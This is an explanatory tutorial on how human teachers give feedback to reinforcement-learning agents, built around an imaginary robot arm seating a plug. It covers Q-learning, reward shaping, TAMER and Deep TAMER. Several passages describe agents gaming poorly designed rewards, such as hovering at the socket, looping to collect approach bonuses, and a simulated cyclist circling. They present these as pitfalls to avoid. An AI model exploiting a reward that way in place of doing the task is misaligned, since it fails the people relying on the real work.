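# Human Teachers in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Kinds of Feedback and When to Intervene

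## What a human teacher adds to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, control robots and write text. An engineer can define the reward and leave the program to learn alone, but in practice people take part at many points. They can judge what the program did, tell it what to do next, limit what it tries, or take over the controls. Researchers call this interactive or human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. Its practical questions are what kind of feedback a person should give and when to step in.

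The example here is an imaginary robot arm that has to push an electrical plug into a socket. It learns the task in a simulator, and its owners then put it to work on a real bench. The numbers given for it are illustrative, not measured.

### How the arm learns from reward

The learning program is the *agent*. Ten times a second it reads the *state*, which consists of the plug's position relative to the socket, the joint angles and the force at the wrist. It then picks an *action*, such as a one-millimetre move or a small twist. The simulator returns a new state and a number, the *reward*, which here is 1 when the plug seats and 0 otherwise. An *episode* ends when the plug seats or after 200 steps (20 seconds). The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each state, and learning consists of changing that rule.

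The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99. An agent that collects a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so discounting favours speed. It can also make an agent short-sighted. At a tenth of a second per step, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. That would be a bad choice for the arm, because a plug that seats after 200 steps would be worth about 0.000035 at the start of the episode, compared with about 0.13 if γ is 0.99.

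Most algorithms estimate how much return lies ahead. The *value* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Q is the handier of the two for making decisions, as Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, point out, because it lets the agent compare its options directly. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the action values of the best possible policy by correcting Q after every step:

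Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α scales the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose every Q starts at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. The first time a final push seats the plug, the Q of that push rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the arm makes the move just before that push, it gets no reward, but it reaches a state where one action now has a Q of 0.5. The Q of the earlier move therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25. The value of seating the plug spreads backward in this way, one move at a time.

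An agent that always took the action with the highest Q would stick with the first thing that worked, so an agent also has to *explore*. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, it takes the highest-Q action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

When there are only a few states, Q fits in a table. But the arm's joint angles and forces vary continuously, and there are too many possible camera images to list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs approximate the values. Some methods train the policy directly instead. Actor-critic methods train both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and use the critic's error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), to make the action the agent just took more or less likely.

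### Learning from someone else's experience

Neural networks need a great deal of data, so many agents keep a *replay buffer*, a memory of past steps that the algorithm samples repeatedly. Each step is stored as a state, action, reward and next state (*Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features*, 2022).

This reuse works because the correction in the Q-learning formula uses the best action available in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there. The data therefore need not come from the current policy. Algorithms with this property are called *off-policy*. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates depend on the agent's current behaviour.

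This matters for human teaching because if a technician takes the controls and seats the plug by hand, an off-policy algorithm can store those steps in the buffer and learn from them as it would from its own. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the buffer as a mixture of experience from earlier policies, and says that a policy derived from it could in theory do at least as well as the best of them. A few competent insertions by hand could raise that minimum, though training may still fall short of it. Stored data also have gaps. If the technician never jams the plug, for example, the demonstrations contain no data on how to free a jammed one. *CoupVisor* (2026), a work on learning from game logs, identifies *distribution shift* as the characteristic failure of an agent that learns only from a fixed record and cannot try anything new. In distribution shift,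 the policy proposes actions that the record never covered.

### Where reward falls short

The table stays full of zeros until the plug seats once, because every reward is 0, every next state has an estimated value of 0, and so every correction is 0. The arm can run for a week and learn nothing. How long it takes to succeed by chance depends on the task, but it can be very long. For example, the last stretch might need six particular moves in a row, with twelve moves to choose from each time, and any wrong move might jam the plug and end the attempt. Random choice would then succeed about once in three million attempts (12⁶). At twenty seconds per attempt, including the reset, one success would take an average of nearly two years of continuous work on a real bench.

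The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, in which the engineer adds smaller rewards along the way, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 0.05 for every step that the plug spends within a millimetre of the socket's mouth, and still receives 1 for seating it, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, an arm that hovers at the mouth for 200 steps earns a return of about 4.3, while one that goes straight in earns about 1. Because the algorithm maximizes return, it will learn to hover. An engineer can fix this by rewarding progress and penalizing retreat, but only after noticing the problem, which the reward curve doesn't reveal because it keeps rising.

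In their survey and position paper *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) count a wrongly specified reward among the basic errors that can go unnoticed at the start of a project. They give the example of a forestry robot that never learns to navigate properly because of such an error. They also warn that a very specific and complex reward can keep an agent from discovering action sequences that no person had thought of.

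Simulators exist largely because practice on real hardware is difficult. Retzlaff and colleagues write that real-world samples are expensive, complex and slow to collect, that exploration carries safety risks, and that resources such as energy are strictly limited. An exploring robot arm deliberately tries actions that may be wrong, and on real hardware those actions can bend pins and crack sockets. Simulation avoids the breakage, but every simulator leaves something out, such as the drag of the plug's cable or wear in the socket. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between simulator and world that makes a policy behave differently in the two.

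In principle, a person can help with all of this. Someone watching the hovering arm sees at once that it is not doing the job, whatever its score. Someone who knows how plugs behave can suggest a tilt that random search would take months to find, or stop the arm before it bends a pin. A teacher can also supply a better action, whereas reward only rates the action the agent took. Retzlaff and colleagues consider the case for human involvement strongest in tasks where a reward function is hard or impossible to define. The plug task is a mild case because it is easy to check whether the plug is seated, and the agent mostly needs a teacher's help in learning how to seat it.

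### Where the idea of a teacher comes from

The idea of a human teaching a machine is as old as artificial intelligence. Turing (1950) proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He described a machine that becomes less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward, and he reported modest success with one such machine of his own. But he thought reward and punishment could be only part of teaching, because on their own they give the pupil no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He also wanted "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. John McCarthy pursued teaching through language with his Advice Taker, a proposed program that could learn by being told, which he presented in 1958 and published as *Programs with Common Sense*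 (1959). A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal brought human teachers into reinforcement learning, in what Retzlaff and colleagues count among the earliest works on interactive reinforcement learning. Their human trainers sent a simulated robot positive or negative signals, and used the reward button both to grade what the robot had done and to steer what it would do next.

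Turing's limit can be calculated for the arm. Singling out one six-move sequence among three million takes about 21.5 bits. A teacher who can answer only yes or no needs at least 22 signals to be sure of conveying it, even with a perfect scheme of questions, while a teacher who can name each move needs six. This assumes that the teacher knows the right move, which is far from certain for a one-millimetre adjustment under a gripper. Even so, the kind of signal matters as much as the amount, which is why later researchers distinguished many kinds of critique, advice and guidance.

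### Two claims about when people are needed

Retzlaff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a human-in-the-loop process from beginning to end, even when the finished agent works alone. They divide human involvement into four phases.

- **Development.** Specialists define the problem, which for the arm means choosing what it senses, which moves it can make and what earns reward.
- **Learning.** The agent trains, and a person who knows the task can score its behaviour, suggest actions, state preferences, give demonstrations or forbid certain moves.
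- **Evaluation.** Developers and domain experts test the trained agent and decide whether it is ready, needs more training, or has been solving the wrong problem.
- **Deployment.** The arm goes to work on the bench, and its developers decide whether it should keep learning, keep a fixed policy, or retrain when conditions change.

The phases form a cycle because a project can return to an earlier phase after evaluation. If the arm hovers, the project ought to go all the way back to development, because more training on the same reward would only reinforce the hovering.

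The same paper's background section makes two claims about when a person should step in. One is that "the first indicator of the need for human intervention is poor model performance", because a bad model is more likely to produce suboptimal policies, which earn less reward than the best available. The other is that "good models can also lead to suboptimal policies in deployment scenarios" because of the sim-to-real gap. The paper also cautions that human interventions are not always perfect or beneficial, and that users may need training and an informative interface before their help is useful.

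Both claims sound like common sense, but Retzlaff and colleagues offer no data for either. The claim about poor performance also leaves open what counts as performance. The hovering arm earns a high reward, so a person who watches only the score has no reason to step in. Experiments would have to show whether low scores are a good signal to intervene in general.

The claim about deployment is unclear for a different reason. The word "model" could mean either the trained agent or the simulator. Retzlaff and colleagues use it for the agent through most of their survey, where people train "the model" and then test whether "the model" is ready. But a model that *produces* policies sounds more like the simulator an agent learns in than the agent itself. Their remark that simulations always "under-model" the real world also suggests the simulator.

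If the model is the agent, the claim is that an agent can do well in simulation and badly on the bench. Testing this requires running the same policy, unchanged, in both places. An arm that seats 98 plugs out of 100 in the simulator and 60 out of 100 on the bench would be an example. If the model is the simulator, the claim is the stronger and odder one that a simulator can match reality closely and still produce a policy that fails there. The same two success rates would not support that claim, since a crude simulator could produce them just as easily. Someone would first have to show that the simulator is good by a measure independent of the policy, for example by comparing the contact forces it predicts with those that sensors record as a real plug goes in, and then show that the policy fails on the bench.

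## The kinds of critique, advice and guidance

Suppose a technician sees the arm jam the plug against the rim of the socket. She can press a thumbs-down button, tell the arm to tilt back two degrees, forbid sideways moves while the plug touches the rim, or take the controls and free the plug herself. Each intervention requires something different from her and gives the agent different information, so an algorithm designed for one can learn the wrong thing from another.

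### Questions to ask of any signal

A signal can concern what the agent has just done or what it should do next, and the program has to attach each signal to the right state. If the technician says "tilt back" before a push, the words apply to the arm's current state, but if she says it afterwards, they apply to a state the arm has already left. The arm acts ten times a second, so someone who reacts half a second late is commenting on a move five steps back.

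A teacher can also use a signal to judge an action or to tell the agent which action to take. If the technician names the right one of the arm's twelve moves, the arm gets more information than it would from a yes or no. Najar and Chetouani point out that an agent that receives only judgements still has to explore by trial and error, though it can stop exploring in a state once it has tried the best action and its teacher has approved.

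Signals also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A judgement of a single action is precise, but people often can't give one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that when a robot has many joints and an unfamiliar body, it is hard to tell whether a particular action in a particular state was good. People find it easier to judge a longer sequence whose outcome they can see. However, one bad mark for a 200-step episode doesn't identify the step that caused the failure, so the agent has to work that out over many episodes.

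Whether the teacher must be able to do the task depends on the signal. A teacher who judges only needs to recognise a good result, and Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent trained on people's scores outperformed them at the task. A teacher who instructs must know the right move, and one who demonstrates must be able to do the task through the robot's controls. An electrician who has seated plugs by hand for thirty years may be unable to do that. Najar and Chetouani add that people with limited mobility may be unable to demonstrate a task but can still give instructions. Demonstration is better suited to fast tasks, because nobody can name ten moves a second, but a person with a joystick can supply them continuously.

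Some signals are not meant as teaching, such as a wince from the technician when the plug scrapes the rim. Retzlaff and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from gestures, vocalisations and facial expressions as well as from what a teacher says outright. These signals take the teacher almost no effort, but a program needs a separate model to interpret them, and it is hard to tell from a wince whether the technician is reacting to the arm or to a text message.

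### What researchers call them

Najar and Chetouani define *advice* as any teaching signal that a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task, which excludes demonstrations. They divide it into general and contextual advice. *General advice* doesn't depend on the state of the task, so a teacher can give it before training starts. It may be a constraint, such as a limit on wrist force, or an instruction in the form of an if-then rule or a step-by-step plan. *Contextual advice* depends on the state in which the teacher gives it, and the agent has to infer part of its meaning from that state. This makes it easier to give but more ambiguous. If the technician says "tilt left" when the plug catches on the right side of the rim, the agent has to work out whether to tilt left at every contact or only at contacts like that one.

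Najar and Chetouani divide contextual advice into *guidance*, which is about future actions, and *feedback*, which is about past ones. In its most specific sense, guidance means suggesting a limited set of actions, and they call a suggestion of one action a *contextual instruction*. Feedback is *evaluative* if it grades what the agent did and *corrective* if it also supplies the right action. They count a preference between two recorded attempts as evaluative.

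Other authors use the same words differently. Retzlaff and colleagues mention critique, advice and guidance side by side, then list binary scores, action advice, preferences and subgoals as forms of human advice. A thumbs-down therefore counts as advice in their survey, as it does in Najar and Chetouani's, although Najar and Chetouani acknowledge that researchers commonly treat advice and critique as separate categories. Zhang and colleagues use "guidance" as the broad term for demonstrations, evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals, records of where a person looked, and recordings of behaviour without the actions that produced it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lists a 2021 survey by Zhang and others under "human guidance".

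Researchers can also classify the same act by a teacher differently. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking an action can count as strong negative feedback, but under Najar and Chetouani's division, ruling out an action in advance would be guidance. If "guidance" sped up learning in one experiment and not in another, readers should first check that both experiments tested the same thing. Here, *critique* means a judgement of behaviour already shown, *advice* means a recommended action given before the agent acts, and *guidance* means steering that stops short of naming the action.

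### Nine dimensions of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes each signal by its position on nine dimensions, drawn from a survey of 141 papers, rather than sorting signals into categories. It uses "feedback" for every signal, including demonstrations and rules. Three of the nine dimensions correspond to questions above: *intent* (to evaluate, instruct, describe, or none), *expression* (explicit or implicit) and *temporal granularity* (a step, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour as a whole).

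- *Engagement* is proactive if the technician speaks up on her own and reactive if she answers a query. When she is free to comment or not, her silence may mean that she approves, or that she has gone to lunch.
- *Target relation* is absolute if she assesses one insertion by itself and relative if she compares it with another.
- *Content level* separates comments on a particular instance ("that push was bad") from comments on a feature ("keep the force low"). It also has a meta level for remarks about the feedback itself, such as "I can't see the left side of the socket from here".
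- *Target actuality* is observed if she comments on something the arm did and hypothetical if she describes or shows something it has not done. If the arm never reaches the socket, observed feedback can't cover insertion at all.
- *Choice set size* is binary for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, discrete for a five-point scale, and infinite for a push on the wrist in any direction.
- *Exclusivity* records whether her signal is the agent's only source of learning or comes on top of others, such as the reward for seating the plug.

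The dimensions work well for classifying feedback, since Metz and colleagues required them to fit every paper in their survey and checked them by building software and interviewing experts. This does not show which dimensions affect how well an agent learns. Some boundaries between categories are also unclear. Metz and colleagues define expression by whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, yet they count a spoken complaint as implicit because a program has to interpret it. For an engineer, whether feedback needs interpretation is probably the more useful test.

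### Ten signals for the robot arm

| Kind | What the teacher does | What the teacher must know | What the agent learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary score | Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a move | Whether the move helped | That the move was good or bad, but not which move would be better |
| Rating | Scores an insertion from 1 to 5 | What a good insertion looks like, and how to use the scale consistently | How good the insertion was on that person's scale |
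| Comparison | Watches two insertions and picks the better one | Which is better, but not by how much | The order of the two |
| Correction | After a jam, says that the arm should have backed off a millimetre | The better move, in hindsight | That its move was wrong, and what to do in that state instead |
| Action advice | Says "tilt left" before the next move | The right move for the present state, in time to say it | One recommended action |
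| Ruled-out actions | Forbids sideways moves while the plug touches the rim | Which moves do harm, but not which is best | A smaller set of moves to search |
| Subgoal | Tells the arm to line the plug up with the socket before pushing | The stages of the task, but not the joint movements | An intermediate state to aim for |
| Description | Explains that high force without forward motion means a jam | General facts about the task, in terms the arm's sensors can detect | A rule or feature that applies in many states |
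| Demonstration | Steers the arm through a whole insertion | How to do the task with this arm | A sequence of states and actions that works |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls as a jam develops, frees the plug and hands back control | When to step in, and how to recover from the arm's mistakes | That the situation was going wrong, and one way out of it |

One act can belong to several rows of the table. A takeover includes a short demonstration, and grabbing the robot's wrist can be a correction or a takeover, depending on how long the teacher holds on.

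Najar and Chetouani order the kinds of signal by how much control they give the teacher. The teacher has no control when the agent learns alone from reward, a little with evaluative feedback, more with corrective feedback, and more still with instructions. Demonstrations give the most control because the teacher controls the execution of the task as well as the learning. For example, a technician who demonstrates a task by moving a robot arm with a joystick determines what the arm does, while an agent that receives an instruction can still do something else.

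### Where a signal enters learning

Najar and Chetouani identify four places where a program can use a signal.

- **Reward.** The program adds the signal to the task reward, so that its effect spreads back to earlier moves as the effect of any reward does.
- **Value function.** The program changes its estimate of the action's value directly, so that a thumbs-up counts as a verdict on the action's long-run worth.
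- **Policy.** The program makes the action more or less probable without going through the task's reward or value estimates.
- **Choice of action.** The signal decides or narrows what the agent does at that moment and changes nothing else, so the agent learns only from what happens next.

The same kind of signal can be used at different points in the learning program. Najar and Chetouani found published systems that use contextual instructions at each of the four points. An engineer could have the program respond to "tilt left" by giving the arm a bonus for that move, raising the move's Q-value, raising its probability, or carrying it out. If the advice is bad, carrying it out does the least lasting damage, because the program's stored values will then reflect the poor result instead of the technician's opinion.

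### Every signal as a noisy choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single model for many of these signals. The model assumes that a teacher chooses each signal from several options and tends to choose the one whose consequences she likes best. The agent can then infer from her choice what reward she has in mind.

The *choice set* C contains the options the teacher had. In a comparison, the set is explicit because she sees both clips. When she presses a stop button, the set is implicit, and its two options are to press the button or leave it alone.

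The *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. This is necessary because a reward r applies to a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in an attempt, and not to a button press. Pressing stop translates into the motion so far followed by standing still, and leaving the button alone translates into whatever the arm was about to do.

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. The probability that she chooses option c\* is then:

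P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The sum runs over every option c in C. If an option fits many trajectories, as a spoken instruction usually does, the model uses their average reward. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each candidate reward by the probability of the teacher's choice under that reward and rescaling the beliefs to add up to one.

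Suppose the technician compares a fast, rough insertion with a slow, gentle one and picks the slow one. The agent initially thinks she is equally likely to value speed or gentleness, and that the insertion matching her preference is worth one point more to her. With β at 1, she would pick the slow insertion 73% of the time if she valued gentleness and 27% of the time if she valued speed, so the agent's belief that she values gentleness rises from 50% to 73%. With β at 5, it would rise above 99%. The accuracy of this belief depends on the value of β, which someone has to assume or estimate.

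A correction takes more work. Suppose the technician pushes the wrist aside while the arm is moving. Her choice set contains every displacement Δq that she could have applied at that moment, but a push at one instant is not a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues therefore translate it into the path closest to the planned one that keeps the same start and end and passes through the point to which she moved the wrist. Their measure of closeness links neighbouring points in time, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping aside for a single step. The formula becomes:

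P(Δq | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(Δq))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(Δq′)))

Here the sum runs over all the displacements Δq′ that she could have applied.

Suppose the planned path runs close to a cable clip, and she pushes the wrist 10 mm away from it. To keep the arithmetic short, assume she has only three options (no push, 10 mm or 20 mm), β is 1, and the agent starts with three equally likely candidates for what she wants. The rewards are invented for illustration.

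| What she may want | Reward for no push | Reward for 10 mm | Reward for 20 mm | Chance that she pushes 10 mm | Agent's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortest path | 0 | −1 | −2 | 24% | 22% |
| Some clearance | 0 | 3 | 1 | 84% | 74% |
| As much clearance as possible | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5% | 4% |

The agent nearly rules out the last candidate because if she had wanted as much clearance as possible, she would probably have pushed harder. A program that only compared the paths before and after the push would miss this and assign 44% to each of the two clearance candidates. Jeon and colleagues also discuss this simpler method, which they call *improvement*. They warn that implicit choice sets are risky because the robot can't observe the options and may infer the wrong reward if it guesses them badly.

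The model represents different kinds of signals as probabilities, so an agent can learn from a comparison, a correction and a press of the stop button together by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the signals are independent given the reward.

Inferring a reward doesn't help much with the plug, though, because the arm mostly needs to learn how to seat it. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that suits this case better, in which each option maps to a single action and the model uses that action's value under the best policy (its Q-value) instead of a reward. "Tilt left" is then evidence that tilting left has a higher Q-value than the other eleven moves.

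### Teachers who do not fit the model

The formula values each option by the behaviour it translates into, but a teacher may choose a signal for its effect on the learner. Suppose the technician notices that the arm shifts its later paths only half as far as she pushes it. She starts pushing it 20 mm to get a 10 mm shift, and the agent infers that she wants 20 mm. Or she praises a clumsy attempt because it was the first to reach the socket and she wants more like it. Both are sensible ways to teach, but an agent using the formula misinterprets them.

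People do teach this way. Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers used the reward button to guide what the agent did next. Najar and Chetouani report that this tends to happen when trainers can only give scores, and that learning suffers because the algorithm treats every score as an evaluation of past actions. Retzlaff and colleagues note that trainers tend to give more positive than negative feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm whose designers assumed that scores depend on the agent's current skill, so trainers praise a decent approach less once it becomes routine. The technician might then give a move a thumbs-up in the first week and no feedback on the same move in the third, despite still wanting the same behavior.

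Jeon and colleagues deal with part of this. Citing studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they expected of it, Jeon and colleagues translate a punishment into the trajectory the person expected to see. This allows the technician's standards to rise as the arm improves. But the agent has to guess the technician's expectations, which, like an implicit choice set, it can't observe.

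In the formula, errors are random and become rarer as the gap in reward grows, but mistaken beliefs cause consistent errors. A technician who wrongly believes the plug goes in upside down will give the same bad correction every time, and the agent will become more confident with each repetition. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

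## Learning from critique: scores and comparisons

A score takes the technician almost no effort to give, but it can mean several things. If she presses +1 as the plug nears the socket, she may mean that the last move was right, or only that it was better than what the arm usually does. Every algorithm that learns from critique has some such interpretation built in, and the same button presses can teach the arm very different behaviour depending on that interpretation.

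### Adding the score to the reward

The obvious method is to treat the score as extra reward. If h is the technician's +1 or −1 (or 0 when she presses nothing), the arm learns from

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + h

Suppose she presses +1 whenever the plug reaches the socket opening. With γ at 0.99, an arm that reaches the opening after 10 steps and inserts the plug after 20 has a return of about 1.7. An arm that reaches the opening, backs away and returns every 10 steps for a whole episode collects 20 scores, for a return of about 8.2. The algorithm will therefore learn to approach the socket repeatedly and never insert the plug.

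She could cancel the gain by pressing −1, but only if she did so at every retreat. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which programs that treated human scores as reward often fell into such loops, known as *positive reward cycles*. Hand-written rewards cause them too. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on reward shaping, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

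### Shaping that does not pay for loops

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that can't create such loops. The engineer gives every state a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this pays over an episode of T steps, discount each payment and add them up:

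[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, so only the first and last terms of this telescoping sum remain. If the engineer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the arm started.

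For the arm, let Φ be 1 at the socket's mouth and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at the mouth adds 0.99 to the reward, each step of waiting there subtracts 0.01, and backing away subtracts 1. An arm that arrives and retreats at once gets a discounted total of 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, and waiting before it retreats doesn't change that total. Repeating the loop twenty times also gains nothing. An arm that seats the plug after 20 steps loses the bonus when the episode ends but keeps the task reward, which is worth 0.82 when discounted to the start.

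The guarantee covers the whole policy. Klassen's lecture goes through the proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best action values and rearranges the terms. The result is that the best action values with shaping are the old ones minus Φ(s):

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it does not change the order of the actions, and the best action with shaping is also the best without it.

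A bonus that adds up to zero can still help because the agent gets a signal when it first approaches the goal, instead of waiting for its first success. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at the potential instead of at zero. So the shaping acts as an initial guess at the values. The best guess would be the true value of each state, and Klassen points out that learning then becomes easy because every state's remaining value is zero. In one of the test problems, an agent crosses a grid on which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 roughly estimates the number of moves left, and the potential was the negative of that estimate.

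This guarantee doesn't cover the technician's button presses. She scores moves as she sees them, and gives +1 for an approach without a matching penalty for a retreat. A potential has to be a function of the state, and an engineer usually writes it before training. Robotics engineers often work without the guarantee too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards that can change the best policy.

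### TAMER: predicting the score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave up the idea that a score is reward. Their argument was that an attentive trainer has already thought about where a move will lead. If the technician approves of a small retreat that frees a jammed plug, her +1 already takes account of the insertion that follows, so the agent has no need to add up future scores. It only needs to know which action she would score highest now. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts her score for action a in state s. At each time step the program does the following:

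1. It reads any score h that has come in since the last step.
2. If there is one, it compares h with the score that Ĥ predicted and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. If there is none, it changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or gone home satisfied.
3. It reads the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted score.

Knox and Stone found that an agent that always took the highest-scoring action still explored enough in their tasks, because a trainer who dislikes an action keeps lowering its score until another action ranks higher. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

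This also removes the incentive to repeat the approach. At the socket's mouth, the arm compares the predicted scores for pushing and retreating, and neither score includes the praise it could earn by approaching again.

The second step has to allow for the technician's reaction time. TAMER assumes a probability distribution for her delay and gives each recent move a share of the credit equal to the probability that she meant that move. In one task, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. For the arm, each of the four moves in that window would get a quarter of the credit.

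Suppose the predicted scores for the four moves are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the technician presses +1. With each move weighted 0.25, the combined prediction is 0.3, so the error is 0.7. If the program stores a separate prediction for each move and uses a step size of 0.4, each prediction rises by 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.07, even though the technician may have liked only one of the moves. Over many scores, though, the move she likes will be in the window every time while the moves around it vary, so its prediction should rise the most.

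Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The closest comparable published learning method cleared 5 lines by its third game and 50 at its best, after 120 games. Methods that search directly for a good policy learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The count of three games leaves out two practice runs by each trainer, so it understates the human effort.

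The other task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for it. Knox and Stone compared these with agents that learned alone from reward using SARSA, with settings tuned either for fast early learning or for performance over 20 episodes. On average, the human-trained agents stayed ahead of the SARSA agents tuned for early learning throughout. They led those tuned for 20 episodes for about five episodes before the SARSA agents caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. The results from both tasks suggest that a person can get an agent to a decent policy quickly, but a well-tuned algorithm with a good reward can eventually do better.

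### Handing over to the task reward

Knox and Stone therefore proposed relying on human scores early and on task reward later. A simple formula for this adds the predicted score to the reward with a weight that shrinks after every episode:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βₖ Ĥ(s, a), where βₖ = β₀dᵏ

Here k is the number of finished episodes, β₀ is the starting weight, and d is a number slightly below 1. In a follow-up, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone compared this with other ways of combining the two signals.

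Because the predicted score is now part of the return, the approach loop comes back temporarily. Suppose Ĥ predicts +1 for each approach and 0 for everything else, β₀ is 1 and d is 0.9. At first, looping still has a return of 8.2, compared with 1.7 for inserting the plug. After 21 episodes, the weight is about 0.11, and inserting the plug has a slightly higher return than looping. After 44 episodes, the weight is below 0.01, and the return is 0.08 for looping and 0.83 for inserting the plug.

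The decay factor d has to be chosen carefully, because if the weight shrinks before the arm has ever seated the plug, the arm is left with a reward that is always zero and the technician's scores are wasted. An engineer can also leave the reward unchanged and add βₖĤ(s, a) to the Q-values only when the arm picks an action. The scores then affect which actions the arm picks but not its estimates of return, so they can't make it overvalue a loop.

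### Deep TAMER and the bowling game

The original TAMER used a linear model, a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, which is too simple for camera images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network, which they tested on the Atari game Bowling, where the input is two consecutive screens, or 51,200 numbers. A network of that size would normally need far more data than a person can supply in one sitting, so they made two changes to the training.

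Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network without human help. They used an *autoencoder*, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it from the compressed version. They trained it on screens from random play until it could reduce the two screens to 100 numbers, then kept the part that compresses fixed. The technician's scores are needed only to train the small network that turns those 100 numbers into a predicted score for each action. An engineer could do the same for the arm with a few hours of simulated camera images.

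The program learned from each score immediately, then stored it in a replay buffer and trained on samples from the buffer every ten time steps. The trainers gave a score about once every 25 time steps, and a 15-minute session produced around a thousand scores.

For each pair of a score h and a recent action, the network minimised

loss = w [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is the probability that the trainer meant that action. This differs from the original TAMER, which compares the score with a single blended prediction for the whole window. In the example with four moves, Deep TAMER would pull each move's prediction towards +1 separately, so the move already at 0.6 would have an error of 0.4 and the others an error of 0.8.

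Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a ten-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. The deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

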